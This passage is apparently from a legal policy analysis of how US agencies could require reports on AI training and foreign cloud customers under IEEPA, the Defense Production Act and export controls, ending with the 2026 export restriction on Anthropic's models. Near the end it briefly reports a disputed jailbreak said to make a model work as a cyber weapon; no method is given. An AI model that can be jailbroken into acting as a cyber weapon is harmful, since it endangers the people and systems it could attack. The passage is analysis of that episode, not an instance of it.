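The objection about cost applies mainly to the identity checks. Commerce estimated a total annual cost of between about $270,000 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many companies sell cloud services. The low figure covers 25 providers, and the high figure adds every telecommunications reseller in a census category, although Commerce thought most of them probably resell no cloud services. In the high estimate, running and updating identification programs accounts for 84% of the cost. Handling reports on AI training and reports from foreign resellers accounts for about 9%, and Commerce thought a training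 report would take 20 minutes on average.

Twenty minutes seems optimistic for a form that covers a customer's security history and carries criminal penalties, but even 20 hours would be very little work for a contract worth $140 million. The estimate for identity checks is harder to believe. Commerce assumes that each provider opens between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year, yet it also says that four large companies dominate the market. At about $39 in staff time per account, Commerce's own figure, a global provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend about $39 million annually unless it automated the work.

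Commerce made some concessions to reduce compliance costs. Resellers could adopt their supplier's program, and each provider could adapt its checks to its own risks. Commerce also dropped national identification numbers, which Order 13984 had listed among the records to keep, because it concluded that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

Some commenters doubted that the checks would catch anyone, since skilled hackers can present a false identity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the government's goal, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) said deficiencies in the proposed measures would make them ineffective. This objection is serious for hackers, who may need only a few cheap servers for a few days, but weaker for large training runs. A customer spending $140 million needs the same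 account for months and leaves a trail of contracts and payments that is difficult to fake.

Commenters also warned in 2021 that the threat of special measures would send foreign customers to providers based elsewhere. Commerce responded that it would consider competitive harm before imposing a measure, but this does not help with customers who object to the report itself. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, by Feldgoise and Dohmen, supports the identity checks but recommends delaying the AI reports until Commerce has persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. If developers like the one in Seoul can rent the same chips from a Japanese company without disclosing their plans to the US government, some will do so. Commerce will then lose the reports, and American providers will lose the business. However, waiting for allies could take years, and the government would get no reports in the meantime.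 A narrower duty covering customers with owners in China and a few other countries would avoid much of the problem.

Commenters asked how the rules would fit with the European Union's and California's data protection laws. Commerce said it had tried to make the rules consistent with them, reasoning that either the laws did not protect the information or an exemption applied. It did not say which reason applied to which kind of data, so its answer is little help to a provider deciding whether it may lawfully send a European customer's payment details and IP addresses to the US government. The federal Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose to the government, raises a separate question.

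### Where the proposal stands

When President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instructions to propose requiring reports on AI training and to extend identity checks to foreign resellers. He did not revoke his own Order 13984, and his March 2026 renewal of the cyber emergency cites it. Commerce therefore still has instructions to write rules on identity checks and special measures.

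Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Two summaries of Commerce's regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg do not mention it. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, which covers the 2025 agenda, lists a different cloud rule, on services supplied by companies tied to foreign adversaries rather than services sold to foreign customers. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, which covers the 2026 agenda, omits the proposal from its lists of planned, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules. Both summaries focus on trade rules and could have left it out, so its absence is not proof, but the most likely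 explanation is that Commerce has stopped working on it.

Commerce could revive the identity checks without a new order, although it would be wise to seek new comments because the existing record dates from early 2024. It would also have to renumber the proposal's sections, because in July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved the regulations that the proposal would have amended.

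Reviving the AI report would be harder. Commerce could point to section 7 of Order 13984, which lets it use all the President's IEEPA powers as necessary to carry out the order's purposes. The list of legal authorities at the start of the proposed rule text also includes Order 13984 and an older order on supply chains, but not Order 14110. These arguments are useful but limited, because the purpose of Order 13984 is to stop foreign hackers from using American servers and to help investigate them. A report on a customer suspected of building hacking tools serves that purpose, but a report on every large foreign training run does so only if any large model is assumed to be a hacking tool. Commerce also relied on Order 14110 for the instruction to collect reports on all such runs. A short new presidential order would settle the matter. The administration has instead used export controls to address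 remote use of chips, most recently in the rule that BIS released on November 15, 2026.

### Reports already required under IEEPA

Other agencies do collect reports under IEEPA. The oldest example is Treasury's sanctions. An American bank that freezes property under them must report the freeze within ten business days and file a yearly list of all the frozen property it still holds. Two newer programs come closer to AI training.

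Treasury's outbound-investment program took effect on January 2, 2025, under an order that President Biden signed in August 2023. It covers American investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. An American investor must notify Treasury within 30 days of completing a deal if the Chinese company is developing an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations. The program prohibits the investment if the system was trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The rules apply to systems of any size that are intended for certain uses, such as military ones.

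These training-compute thresholds are in a binding IEEPA regulation, and investors have to apply them with much worse information than a cloud provider has. An investor must ask the Chinese company how much computing power it used or plans to use, while a provider can work out most of the answer from its own invoices. The rule treats investors as knowing whatever a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed, so they cannot avoid the duty by not asking. The regulation is good evidence that companies can comply with a rule based on compute and a "reason to know" standard.

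It is weaker evidence about where to set the threshold. Under the earlier assumptions about utilization, 33 H100s can perform 10^23 operations in 90 days. An investment firm closes a limited number of deals and can study each one, but a large cloud provider may have thousands of customers renting 33 chips. With a threshold of 10^23 operations, Commerce would receive many reports about university projects and company chatbots.

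The order behind the program declared an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including AI, that support their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. This emergency fits a report on Chinese training runs far better than the hacking emergency does. As long as the President keeps renewing it, he could issue a new order directing Commerce to collect such reports and would not need to declare a new emergency. It fits well only for China, because the order names no other country of concern.

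The Justice Department's data security program restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. The rule took effect on April 8, 2025, and Latham & Watkins' *Cybersecurity Regulation in Flux* (2025) called its survival a rare case of continuity between the Biden and Trump administrations. Its legal basis also shows how flexible emergency powers can be, because Biden expanded the existing technology supply-chain emergency to cover sales of data instead of declaring a new one.

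The program requires very few companies to file an annual report about cloud computing. A U.S. company must file if it takes part in restricted transactions involving cloud services and is at least 25% owned by a country of concern or by people and companies linked to one. The report is due by March 1 and covers the previous year. It describes the data, how the company transferred it and who else took part. Companies must also report within 14 days when they reject an offer for a prohibited sale of data, and the Justice Department can demand information under oath about any transaction the rule covers.

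The government would learn little about AI training from these reports. They are required only when sensitive data about Americans is involved, so a Chinese laboratory could rent 30,000 chips in Virginia and train on public web pages without anyone having to report it. An annual report would also arrive too late to warn of a training run. The 14-day report is a closer model for a cloud rule, and its deadline is almost the same as the 15 days that Commerce proposed.

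| | Commerce proposal | Treasury outbound program | Justice data program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | American cloud providers and resellers | American investors | U.S. companies at least 25% owned by a country of concern or linked persons |
| What triggers the report | A foreign customer's training of a large model | Investment in a Chinese developer of a system above 10^23 operations | Restricted data transactions involving cloud services |
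| When | Within 15 days | Within 30 days of completion | By March 1 each year |
| Status | Not finalized | In force since January 2025 | Reports cover transactions from October 2025 |

The Justice rule also addresses a question that the TikTok cases left open. It defines the "informational materials" that IEEPA exempts as expressive material, such as films and publications. That definition excludes databases of genetic or location data, and probably model weights too. A court could reject this reading, since the statute does not contain the word "expressive". But a cloud reporting requirement limited to identities and chip-hours would not depend on the definition.

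Neither program appears to have lost a court case over its reports. That is encouraging for a cloud reporting rule, but companies rarely have much reason to sue over a form, so the lack of a loss doesn't show that a court would uphold the rule. Congress gave the Treasury program firmer support in December 2025, when it wrote a version of it into the annual defense authorization act. Investors who might have challenged the program's use of emergency powers would now have to contend with that statute. No equivalent statute supports reports on cloud customers, and a provider would be reporting on someone else's business, while an investor reports its own deal.

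## The Defense Production Act: collecting information from domestic industry

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about a training run that an American laboratory carries out on American chips, which IEEPA gives it no good way to do. Section 705 requires neither a foreign customer nor a declared emergency. But the information has to relate to the Act's purposes, the penalties are small, and the power expires unless Congress renews it.

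### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act is in force until December 11, 2026. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress sometimes misses the deadline, and most of the Act lapsed from October into November 2025. That December, the annual defense authorization act moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

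Congress then added a shorter extension, from September 30 to December 11, to a bill that funded the government past the end of September. The extension is in Section 2004 of the bill, which appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for September 1. The bill became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would continue government funding through March 19, 2027. Changing the funding date does not extend the DPA, because the Act's expiry date is in a separate provision that must itself be amended. A longer renewal, H.R. 7688, is also pending and would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it still had no companion bill in the Senate in mid-August.

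If Congress misses the deadline again, the effect on section 705 is unclear, because two parts of the Act conflict. The sunset clause (*Termination of chapter* in the U.S. Code) ends all but three sections of Title VII, and section 705 is not among them. Yet section 705 lets the President use its powers while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". The government could argue that ending the power immediately would make those words meaningless. A company could reply that Congress listed the exceptions to the sunset and left section 705 out.

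The extra two years would probably be of little use for AI reporting, even if a court accepted them. The power covers only information needed to administer or enforce the Act, and after a lapse there would be little left to administer. A court could reasonably read the two years as time to investigate earlier violations, and a new demand for reports on training runs would be much harder to justify.

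### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the President obtain information from "any person", require reports and records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department holds this power by delegation and can use it through a regulation, a subpoena or just a questionnaire.

The President may collect only information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense, so Commerce can ask without planning a purchase or a subsidy. The President must also issue regulations ensuring that, before an inquiry starts, an official has defined its scope and purpose and the government has established that no federal or other responsible agency already has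 adequate data.

The section applies regardless of who the customer is or where a threat comes from. Commerce can ask a provider in Virginia about a start-up in California on the same terms as about a company in Shanghai. The Act applies only to the United States and its territories, so a provider's subsidiary in Malaysia could object to a direct demand, but Commerce could still ask the American parent for records it holds in the United States.

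The government may not publish or disclose information if the President deems it confidential or the person who supplied it asks for confidential treatment, unless the President finds that keeping it secret would harm national defense. Officials who willfully break this rule commit a crime. When a cloud provider files a report on a customer, only the provider can ask for confidential treatment, so the customer has to rely on the provider to do so.

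The rule's limits on sharing within the government are also unclear. Between 1953 and 1992, section 705 expressly barred officials from passing one group of old records collected by the Office of Price Stabilization to most other federal agencies. Congress has since removed that language, and the remaining text doesn't mention transfers between agencies. Before handing over a list of its largest customers, a provider would want Commerce to settle this by regulation.

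The Act's penalties are small. A willful refusal to report carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, though the possibility of prison matters to the executives who decide whether to respond. H.R. 7688 would raise the Act's maximum fine to $100,000. A general federal sentencing law may allow a fine of $200,000 for a company, but that is far less than the $280 million that IEEPA could allow for a large training contract. The government's better remedy is to ask a court to order compliance, because a company that disobeys the order can be held in contempt.

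### Demanding information and demanding a product

Section 705 differs from the Act's better-known powers of compulsion, which are mainly in Title I. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I.

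Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept contracts. Rozenshtein describes the priority power as routine in defense procurement, but the broader powers as largely untested. For example, it is unclear whether the government can force a company to supply a product it does not normally make. The answer could depend on whether Claude without its usage restrictions is a new product or the same product on different terms.

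Section 705 raises none of those questions, because a company that answers a demand for information still decides what it sells, on what terms and to whom. The government might try to use Title I to make a cloud provider serve the Pentagon before anyone else, whereas it could use section 705 to ask how many chips the provider has and who is using them. A court could reject an aggressive Title I order without doubting the government's right to ask for a report.

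### From industry surveys to AI reports

Commerce has long used section 705 to survey industries that the military depends on. BIS decides what it needs to know, checks whether another agency already has the information, and sends companies a mandatory questionnaire. In January 2024, it began asking companies how they obtained and used older types of computer chip. In 2011, Commerce asked telecommunications companies about foreign-made equipment in their networks and about security incidents. That survey is a useful precedent for surveying cloud providers because it went to network operators and dealt with security as well as production capacity.

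Executive Order 14110 went further. Section 4.2(a) told Commerce to use the Act to require two kinds of information, and the duty on AI developers was to apply "on an ongoing basis". Companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models would report:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
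- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and what the company had done in response

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its location and total computing power. This included owners that did no AI development themselves, such as cloud providers.

Section 4.2(b) set interim thresholds and required Commerce to replace them with its own. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A cluster met the threshold if its machines were in one data center, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

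A cluster would need about 101,000 H100 chips to reach the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, based on the chip's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It would need about half as many if Commerce counted 8-bit operations, and the order did not specify which precision to use. A cluster at the threshold could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% utilization.

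The order gave Commerce 90 days, and by late January 2024 Commerce was demanding reports, especially safety test results, without a new rule. BIS later described a pilot survey it had conducted in 2024. The episode shows that the government can use section 705 quickly when it only needs to question a few companies. Because nobody tested the demands in court, it is much weaker evidence of whether companies would accept a permanent duty.

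### The September 2024 proposal

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed turning the survey into a regular report. It planned to add the requirement to its existing rules on industrial-base surveys and allowed 30 days for comments. The proposal covered American companies and citizens, permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States.

A company would notify BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. It would also notify BIS if it planned to do either within six months. BIS raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. It also left out the lower threshold for biological models.

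The notices would be due every quarter. BIS would then send the company questions about its training plans, security, model weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS could also ask about anything else relevant to the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities that raised national security concerns. The company would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

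A quarterly schedule is better suited to studying an industry than to providing early warning. A developer planning a training run for August would report it to Commerce in the notice due on April 15, more than three months in advance. But if the developer decided on April 20 to start a 60-day run on May 1, the run would be over before the next notice was due on July 15. The 2024 cloud proposal, with its 15-day deadline, would have required an earlier report of that run if the customer was foreign.

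BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at first, and estimated they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That averages at least 333 hours per company, far more than the 20 minutes Commerce estimated for a cloud provider's report on a foreign customer. Most of the difference comes from compiling test results and describing safety measures.

BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025.

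### Reporting a cluster and reporting a customer

The proposal would have required cloud providers to report their own large clusters, but not most of their customers' training runs. The company "conducting" a training run would have had to report it. On a natural reading, that is the developer that supplies the software and data, even if the provider owns all the chips.

| Situation | Developer reports | Cloud provider reports |
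|---|---|---|
| An American start-up rents a separate cluster of 32,500 H100s for a run of 10^26 operations | The training run | Nothing, because the cluster is too small |
| The start-up rents the same number of chips in a cluster of 110,000 | The training run | The cluster |
| A company in Seoul with no American presence rents the 110,000-chip cluster | Nothing, because it is not a covered person | The cluster |
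| An American laboratory trains in its own data center with 110,000 H100s | The training run and the cluster | No provider is involved |

The table assumes that each run exceeds the training threshold and that the clusters meet the network test. In the first case, the 32,500 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the cluster threshold. Commerce would therefore depend on the start-up to report its run and would have no provider report to check it against.

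Section 4.2(c) of the order, on foreign cloud customers, was meant to fill the gap shown by the Seoul case, using IEEPA. On a smaller point, the proposal also left unclear whether a customer with an exclusive lease on a whole cluster would be "coming into possession" of it and so have to report it as well.

BIS could have used its follow-up questions to ask a provider who was renting its cluster. But a duty to answer only if officials think to ask is much weaker than a duty to report automatically, and it would not cover providers whose clusters were below the threshold.

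Section 705 itself does not require this narrow approach. "Any person" includes a cloud provider, and the section does not limit reports to the provider's own activities. Commerce could require providers to report every customer that rents more than a set amount of computing power. It could most easily justify this as a study of capacity. If the military suddenly needed 50,000 chips, officials would have to know which clusters were free, which customers had reserved the rest, and when those contracts ended. They could learn this from reports that listed customer names, chip counts and contract end dates.

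The government would have a harder time justifying the same report as a way to find dangerous models. It would also have to explain why it needed the provider's figures if developers were already reporting their own. The best answer is that a developer's figures are not authoritative until someone checks them, and the provider's billing records allow an independent check. Commerce would do well to put that reason in the rule, because it must look for existing data before requesting more.

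### Whether safety tests concern national defense

Rozenshtein recounts that Republicans attacked the Biden reporting requirements as "overreach". A company could accept that AI matters to the military and that the company itself belongs to the industrial base, yet still argue that requiring it to hand over its safety tests exceeds the government's legal authority.

The claim that these companies are part of the industrial base is fairly strong. The U.S. Code defines that base to include businesses that provide materials or services for national defense, or that the government could reasonably expect to do so. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have been on a large Pentagon cloud contract since December 2022. BIS also argued in its proposal that manufacturers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI models.

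Safety tests are harder to connect to the Act. Officials normally survey the industrial base to learn what companies can make, how much and how soon. A red-team test might check whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Officials can use the result to assess a danger to the public, but a critic could say that it isn't information about industry's ability to supply the armed forces.

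BIS justified collecting test results by arguing that the military can't depend on a model that fails unpredictably or that an enemy can easily manipulate, so the results help officials judge what industry can supply. This argument is persuasive for tests of security and reliability, but weaker for tests of how a model responds to malicious members of the public, because the military might use a version with different safeguards.

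The government could also rely on the Act's definition of "national defense," which covers critical infrastructure protection and homeland security programs, including efforts to prevent terrorist attacks and reduce the country's vulnerability to them. Under Order 14110, the government asked specifically about biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors and about models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Both subjects fit the definition reasonably well. H.R. 7688 would strengthen the case on biological weapons by adding preparation for public health emergencies to the definition.

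A company could reply that the definition refers to "programs" and activities directly related to them, and that a private company's safety test is not a government program. It could add that the government's reading would make almost any dangerous product a defense matter. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, makes a similar complaint about subsidies, arguing that presidents of both parties have relied on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The government would need to connect each type of test to something officials do under the Act, such as planning to protect the power grid. Without that connection, a general demand for information about AI safety would be vulnerable to legal challenge. A company might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authority from Congress for very consequential powers.

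Reports on clusters and chip-hours largely avoid this dispute. They measure industrial capacity, which is what Commerce's surveys have traditionally measured.

### Whether a survey power supports continuous monitoring

Another objection is that a study has a subject and an end, whereas the reporting Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have continued indefinitely. On this view, Commerce was using a power to study an industry as a way to supervise it.

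The government has a good reply in the text of section 705, which lets the President require "reports" and "the keeping of such records" by regulation. Regulations ordinarily create continuing duties. When Congress added the language on industry studies in 2003, it wrote that the President's authority "includes" such studies, which suggests that they are one use of the power among others. The statement of policy in the U.S. Code (2023) also calls on agencies to "continuously assess" the industrial base. This is only modest support, because the statement grants no power of its own and the passage addresses agencies responsible for defense purchasing and concerns their ability to meet production needs.

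From early on, the section has also been used for more than occasional surveys. During the Korean War, the Office of Price Stabilization used it to collect information for running the government's price controls. A critic could reply that officials needed this information to administer controls that Congress had put in the same Act. Those controls expired in 1953, and Congress has never added a program to the DPA for supervising the safety of AI models.

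The open-ended questions were the part of the proposal most vulnerable to legal challenge. Officials are supposed to define an inquiry's scope and purpose before they begin, yet BIS reserved the right to ask about any activity or risk that raised a national security concern. A fixed form would be easier to defend. It could cover the size of each cluster, the largest customers and the dates of their contracts, and BIS could justify repeating the survey by explaining that this information quickly goes out of date.

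Commerce could reduce the legal risk further by sending a new survey each year, each time stating what it wanted to know and why. This would look much more like the surveys companies already answer. But officials would learn of many training runs only after the runs had finished.

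## Export controls: why renting a chip has not counted as exporting it

ECRA, the export-control statute, has no expiration date, unlike the Defense Production Act, and does not require a declared emergency. BIS already uses it to decide who may buy advanced AI chips. But Congress wrote it mainly to control the movement of items, and since 2009 BIS has told cloud providers that renting out computing power is not an export because no item moves.

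### What the act controls

Most of ECRA depends on a few definitions in the U.S. Code (2020):

- An item is a commodity, software or technology.
- Technology includes information necessary for the development, production or use of an item.
- An export includes sending an item out of the United States. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export".
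- A reexport includes sending an item from one foreign country to another, or releasing its technology or source code to a foreign person abroad.
- An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

An H100 chip is a commodity, the program that operates it is software, and the engineering knowledge needed to manufacture it is technology. An hour of computing on the chip is a service, not an item, so nobody can export it under these definitions.

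Congress allowed controls on a few activities even when no item moves. Section 4812 covers activities by "United States persons" anywhere in the world that involve six subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Until December 2022, the last of these covered only military intelligence services. The list does not include ordinary commercial AI training.

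United States persons include American citizens, companies organized under American law and anyone located in the United States. The term therefore covers an American cloud provider and an American engineer who works at its separately incorporated subsidiary in Malaysia, but not the subsidiary itself.

### Who must hand over records

To enforce the act, the Secretary of Commerce may issue subpoenas and require "any person subject to the provisions" to supply records and other information, under section 4820 of the U.S. Code. Section 4813, which appears in CustomsMobile's *Additional authorities*, requires the Secretary to keep lists of controlled items and of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. It also allows the Secretary to require information from American and foreign persons when needed to carry out the act, and to ask for advance notice of an export instead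 of requiring a license.

BIS has used these powers mostly to obtain records about exports. Under the regulation in CustomsMobile's *Producing and inspecting records*, officials may ask anyone in the United States for records that the export rules or a license require that person to keep. If the person refuses, officials can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. People abroad must also produce any records that the rules require them to keep.

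BIS can therefore demand information from a chip exporter in California, or from a data center operator in Malaysia that holds chips under a license. Its authority is less clear over a provider in Virginia that bought its chips from an American distributor and never sends them abroad. But that provider is subject to the controls on helping foreign weapons programs, so BIS could ask for records to check that it has obeyed them.

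BIS might go further and require every provider to report large training runs by Chinese customers, reasoning that it cannot enforce the weapons controls without knowing who is training models. But very few of those customers would have any connection to weapons, so a provider could argue that BIS was using a narrow prohibition to monitor a business that Congress had left outside the act. BIS would have a better case if it asked only about customers with some sign of a military link.

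### The 2009 opinion

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the export rules applied to "grid and cloud computing". BIS (2009) replied on January 13 that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the rules, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider sends the user controlled software or unpublished technical instructions, it is exporting those, but supplying the computing capacity is still not subject to the rules.

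BIS also concluded that when a customer sends its results out of the country, the provider is ordinarily not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. It further concluded that since the service is outside the rules, the provider does not have to ask about the customer's nationality, whereas a know-your-customer duty would require the provider to find out who its customers are.

An advisory opinion applies to the facts the company described, and BIS warned that different facts might create different obligations. The company had told BIS that it could not see which application a customer was running, and that nobody could tell which computer a particular user was on because work moved around a pool of machines.

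One license exception for exported computers carried a condition that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the computers, in person or over a network. BIS decided that the condition did not apply to cloud services where it was impossible to tell the machines apart. A customer that reserves 32,500 particular chips for 90 days is in a different position, and its provider can usually tell that it is training a model. The exception also shows that BIS used conditions on hardware to control remote use long before the AI boom.

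BIS extended its 2009 reasoning in two later opinions. A January 2011 opinion, indexed by BIS as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", concluded that a provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign engineers can see a customer's data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered foreign customers who run a program on an American server without downloading it. It found no export of software, but added that there "may be export of technology in this context". DeButts (2014) wrote that this third opinion completed BIS's guidance for companies selling software over the internet.

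### A Chinese customer in Virginia and Malaysia

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a model on 10,000 H100s. Shipping the chips to China would require a US export license, so the company rents chips in Virginia instead. Later it moves the work to a data center in Malaysia owned by an unrelated Malaysian company.

| | Chips in Virginia | Chips in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | Never leave the United States | Crossed a border when a seller shipped them to the Malaysian company |
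| The customer's code and data | Travel from Shanghai to Virginia | Travel from Shanghai to Malaysia |
| The computing time | A service, so not an item | A service, so not an item |
| The finished weights | Travel from Virginia to Shanghai | Travel from Malaysia to Shanghai |
| The exporter | Nobody for the computing, and ordinarily not the provider for the weights | The seller that shipped the chips |

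If a Shanghai company trains an AI model on chips rented in Virginia, the model's weights are the only thing of value that leaves the country. Under the 2009 opinion, the company is the main beneficiary of that export, but it cannot be the "exporter" because the regulations require an exporter to be in the United States. This would be a serious gap if the weights needed a license, but no entry on the control list currently covers them.

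BIS tried to change that in January 2025 with its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list. The rule also made renting out computing to train such a model for companies based in certain countries a "red flag" for the provider. This approach would have covered providers without overturning the 2009 opinion, because they would have been helping to produce a controlled item that the customer was likely to take abroad. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

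Export controls treat chips sold in Malaysia differently depending on who buys them. If the Shanghai company's own Malaysian subsidiary had bought the chips, the seller would have needed a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 31 confirming that this requirement applies to such companies wherever they operate. By renting the chips instead, the company gets the same computing power, and the only export is the sale to a Malaysian business. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that, before the interim final rule, American export controls did not bar data centers from offering this kind of remote access.

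BIS could have argued that the rental was an in-country transfer because it gave the chips a new end user. But its regulations describe an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and the Shanghai company never receives a chip. A new end use would be easier to argue, since the chips' use can change without anyone receiving them.

### When a provider does need a license

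The 2009 opinion included an exception. BIS wrote that an American provider needs a license if it knows that its computing service will directly assist certain missile programs or chemical and biological weapons. This control, in section 744.6 of the export rules, applies to people and what they do, even when no item moves.

In 2021, BIS expanded section 744.6 to restrict support for military intelligence organizations in China, Russia and several other countries. It defined support to include any contract or service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" these organizations. The rules define the organizations as the intelligence or reconnaissance arms of a country's armed forces, which excludes an ordinary Chinese software company.

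On May 13, 2025, BIS issued a policy statement explaining how these controls apply to AI training. It said that a license may be needed in three situations, when the person involved knows that a model will serve a weapons program or military intelligence:

- A seller exports advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train the model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country.
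- A foreign provider that already has the chips starts using them for that training, which can be an in-country transfer.
- A United States person provides support for the training, wherever the chips are.

The Virginia provider could therefore need a license to rent chips to the Shanghai company if it knew the model was for the Chinese military's intelligence service, but it would not need one if the company was training a shopping assistant.

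This leaves BIS dependent on what providers know about a model's purpose, which is among the things providers are least able to check. The export rules use the same "knowledge" standard that Commerce borrowed for its 2024 cloud proposal, so a provider cannot safely ignore a customer's military contracts. But the statement included no instruction for providers to send BIS regular reports. A provider that discovers a problem can turn the customer away, and BIS may never hear about it. If the provider applies for a license instead, BIS gets most of the information it would want from a report.

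### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department treated the use of a hosted AI model as an export when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12, 2026, about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which customers used over the internet. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located", including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

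The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safety restrictions. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts both sides. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. He also said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

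#### The instrument and its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese customers, but the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

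Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which provides for interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert cited by the Miami Herald said that Commerce had never used this power. Congress expressly allowed Commerce to impose an interim control by informing a person that it needs a license, which supports the government's position. But the power covers technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice.

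Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with section 4817 unless Commerce's other ground was enough by itself.

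The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the export rules, which lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave this risk as his reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the provision to require a license for every foreign person in every country.

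#### What Anthropic was supposed to have exported

Even a sound reason for requiring a license does not settle the question of what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face and considers three possible answers.

The model's weights are the easiest part to treat as "technology" under export controls. But they stay on the company's servers when a customer sends a question, so controlling them would affect some foreign employees and hardly any customers.

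The model's answers do reach the customer. If an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, it arguably counts as technology, and sending it abroad is arguably an export. This is the government's best argument, and it fits the remark about technology in the 2014 opinion. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify which controlled items the models were necessary for. A license requirement for dangerous answers would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

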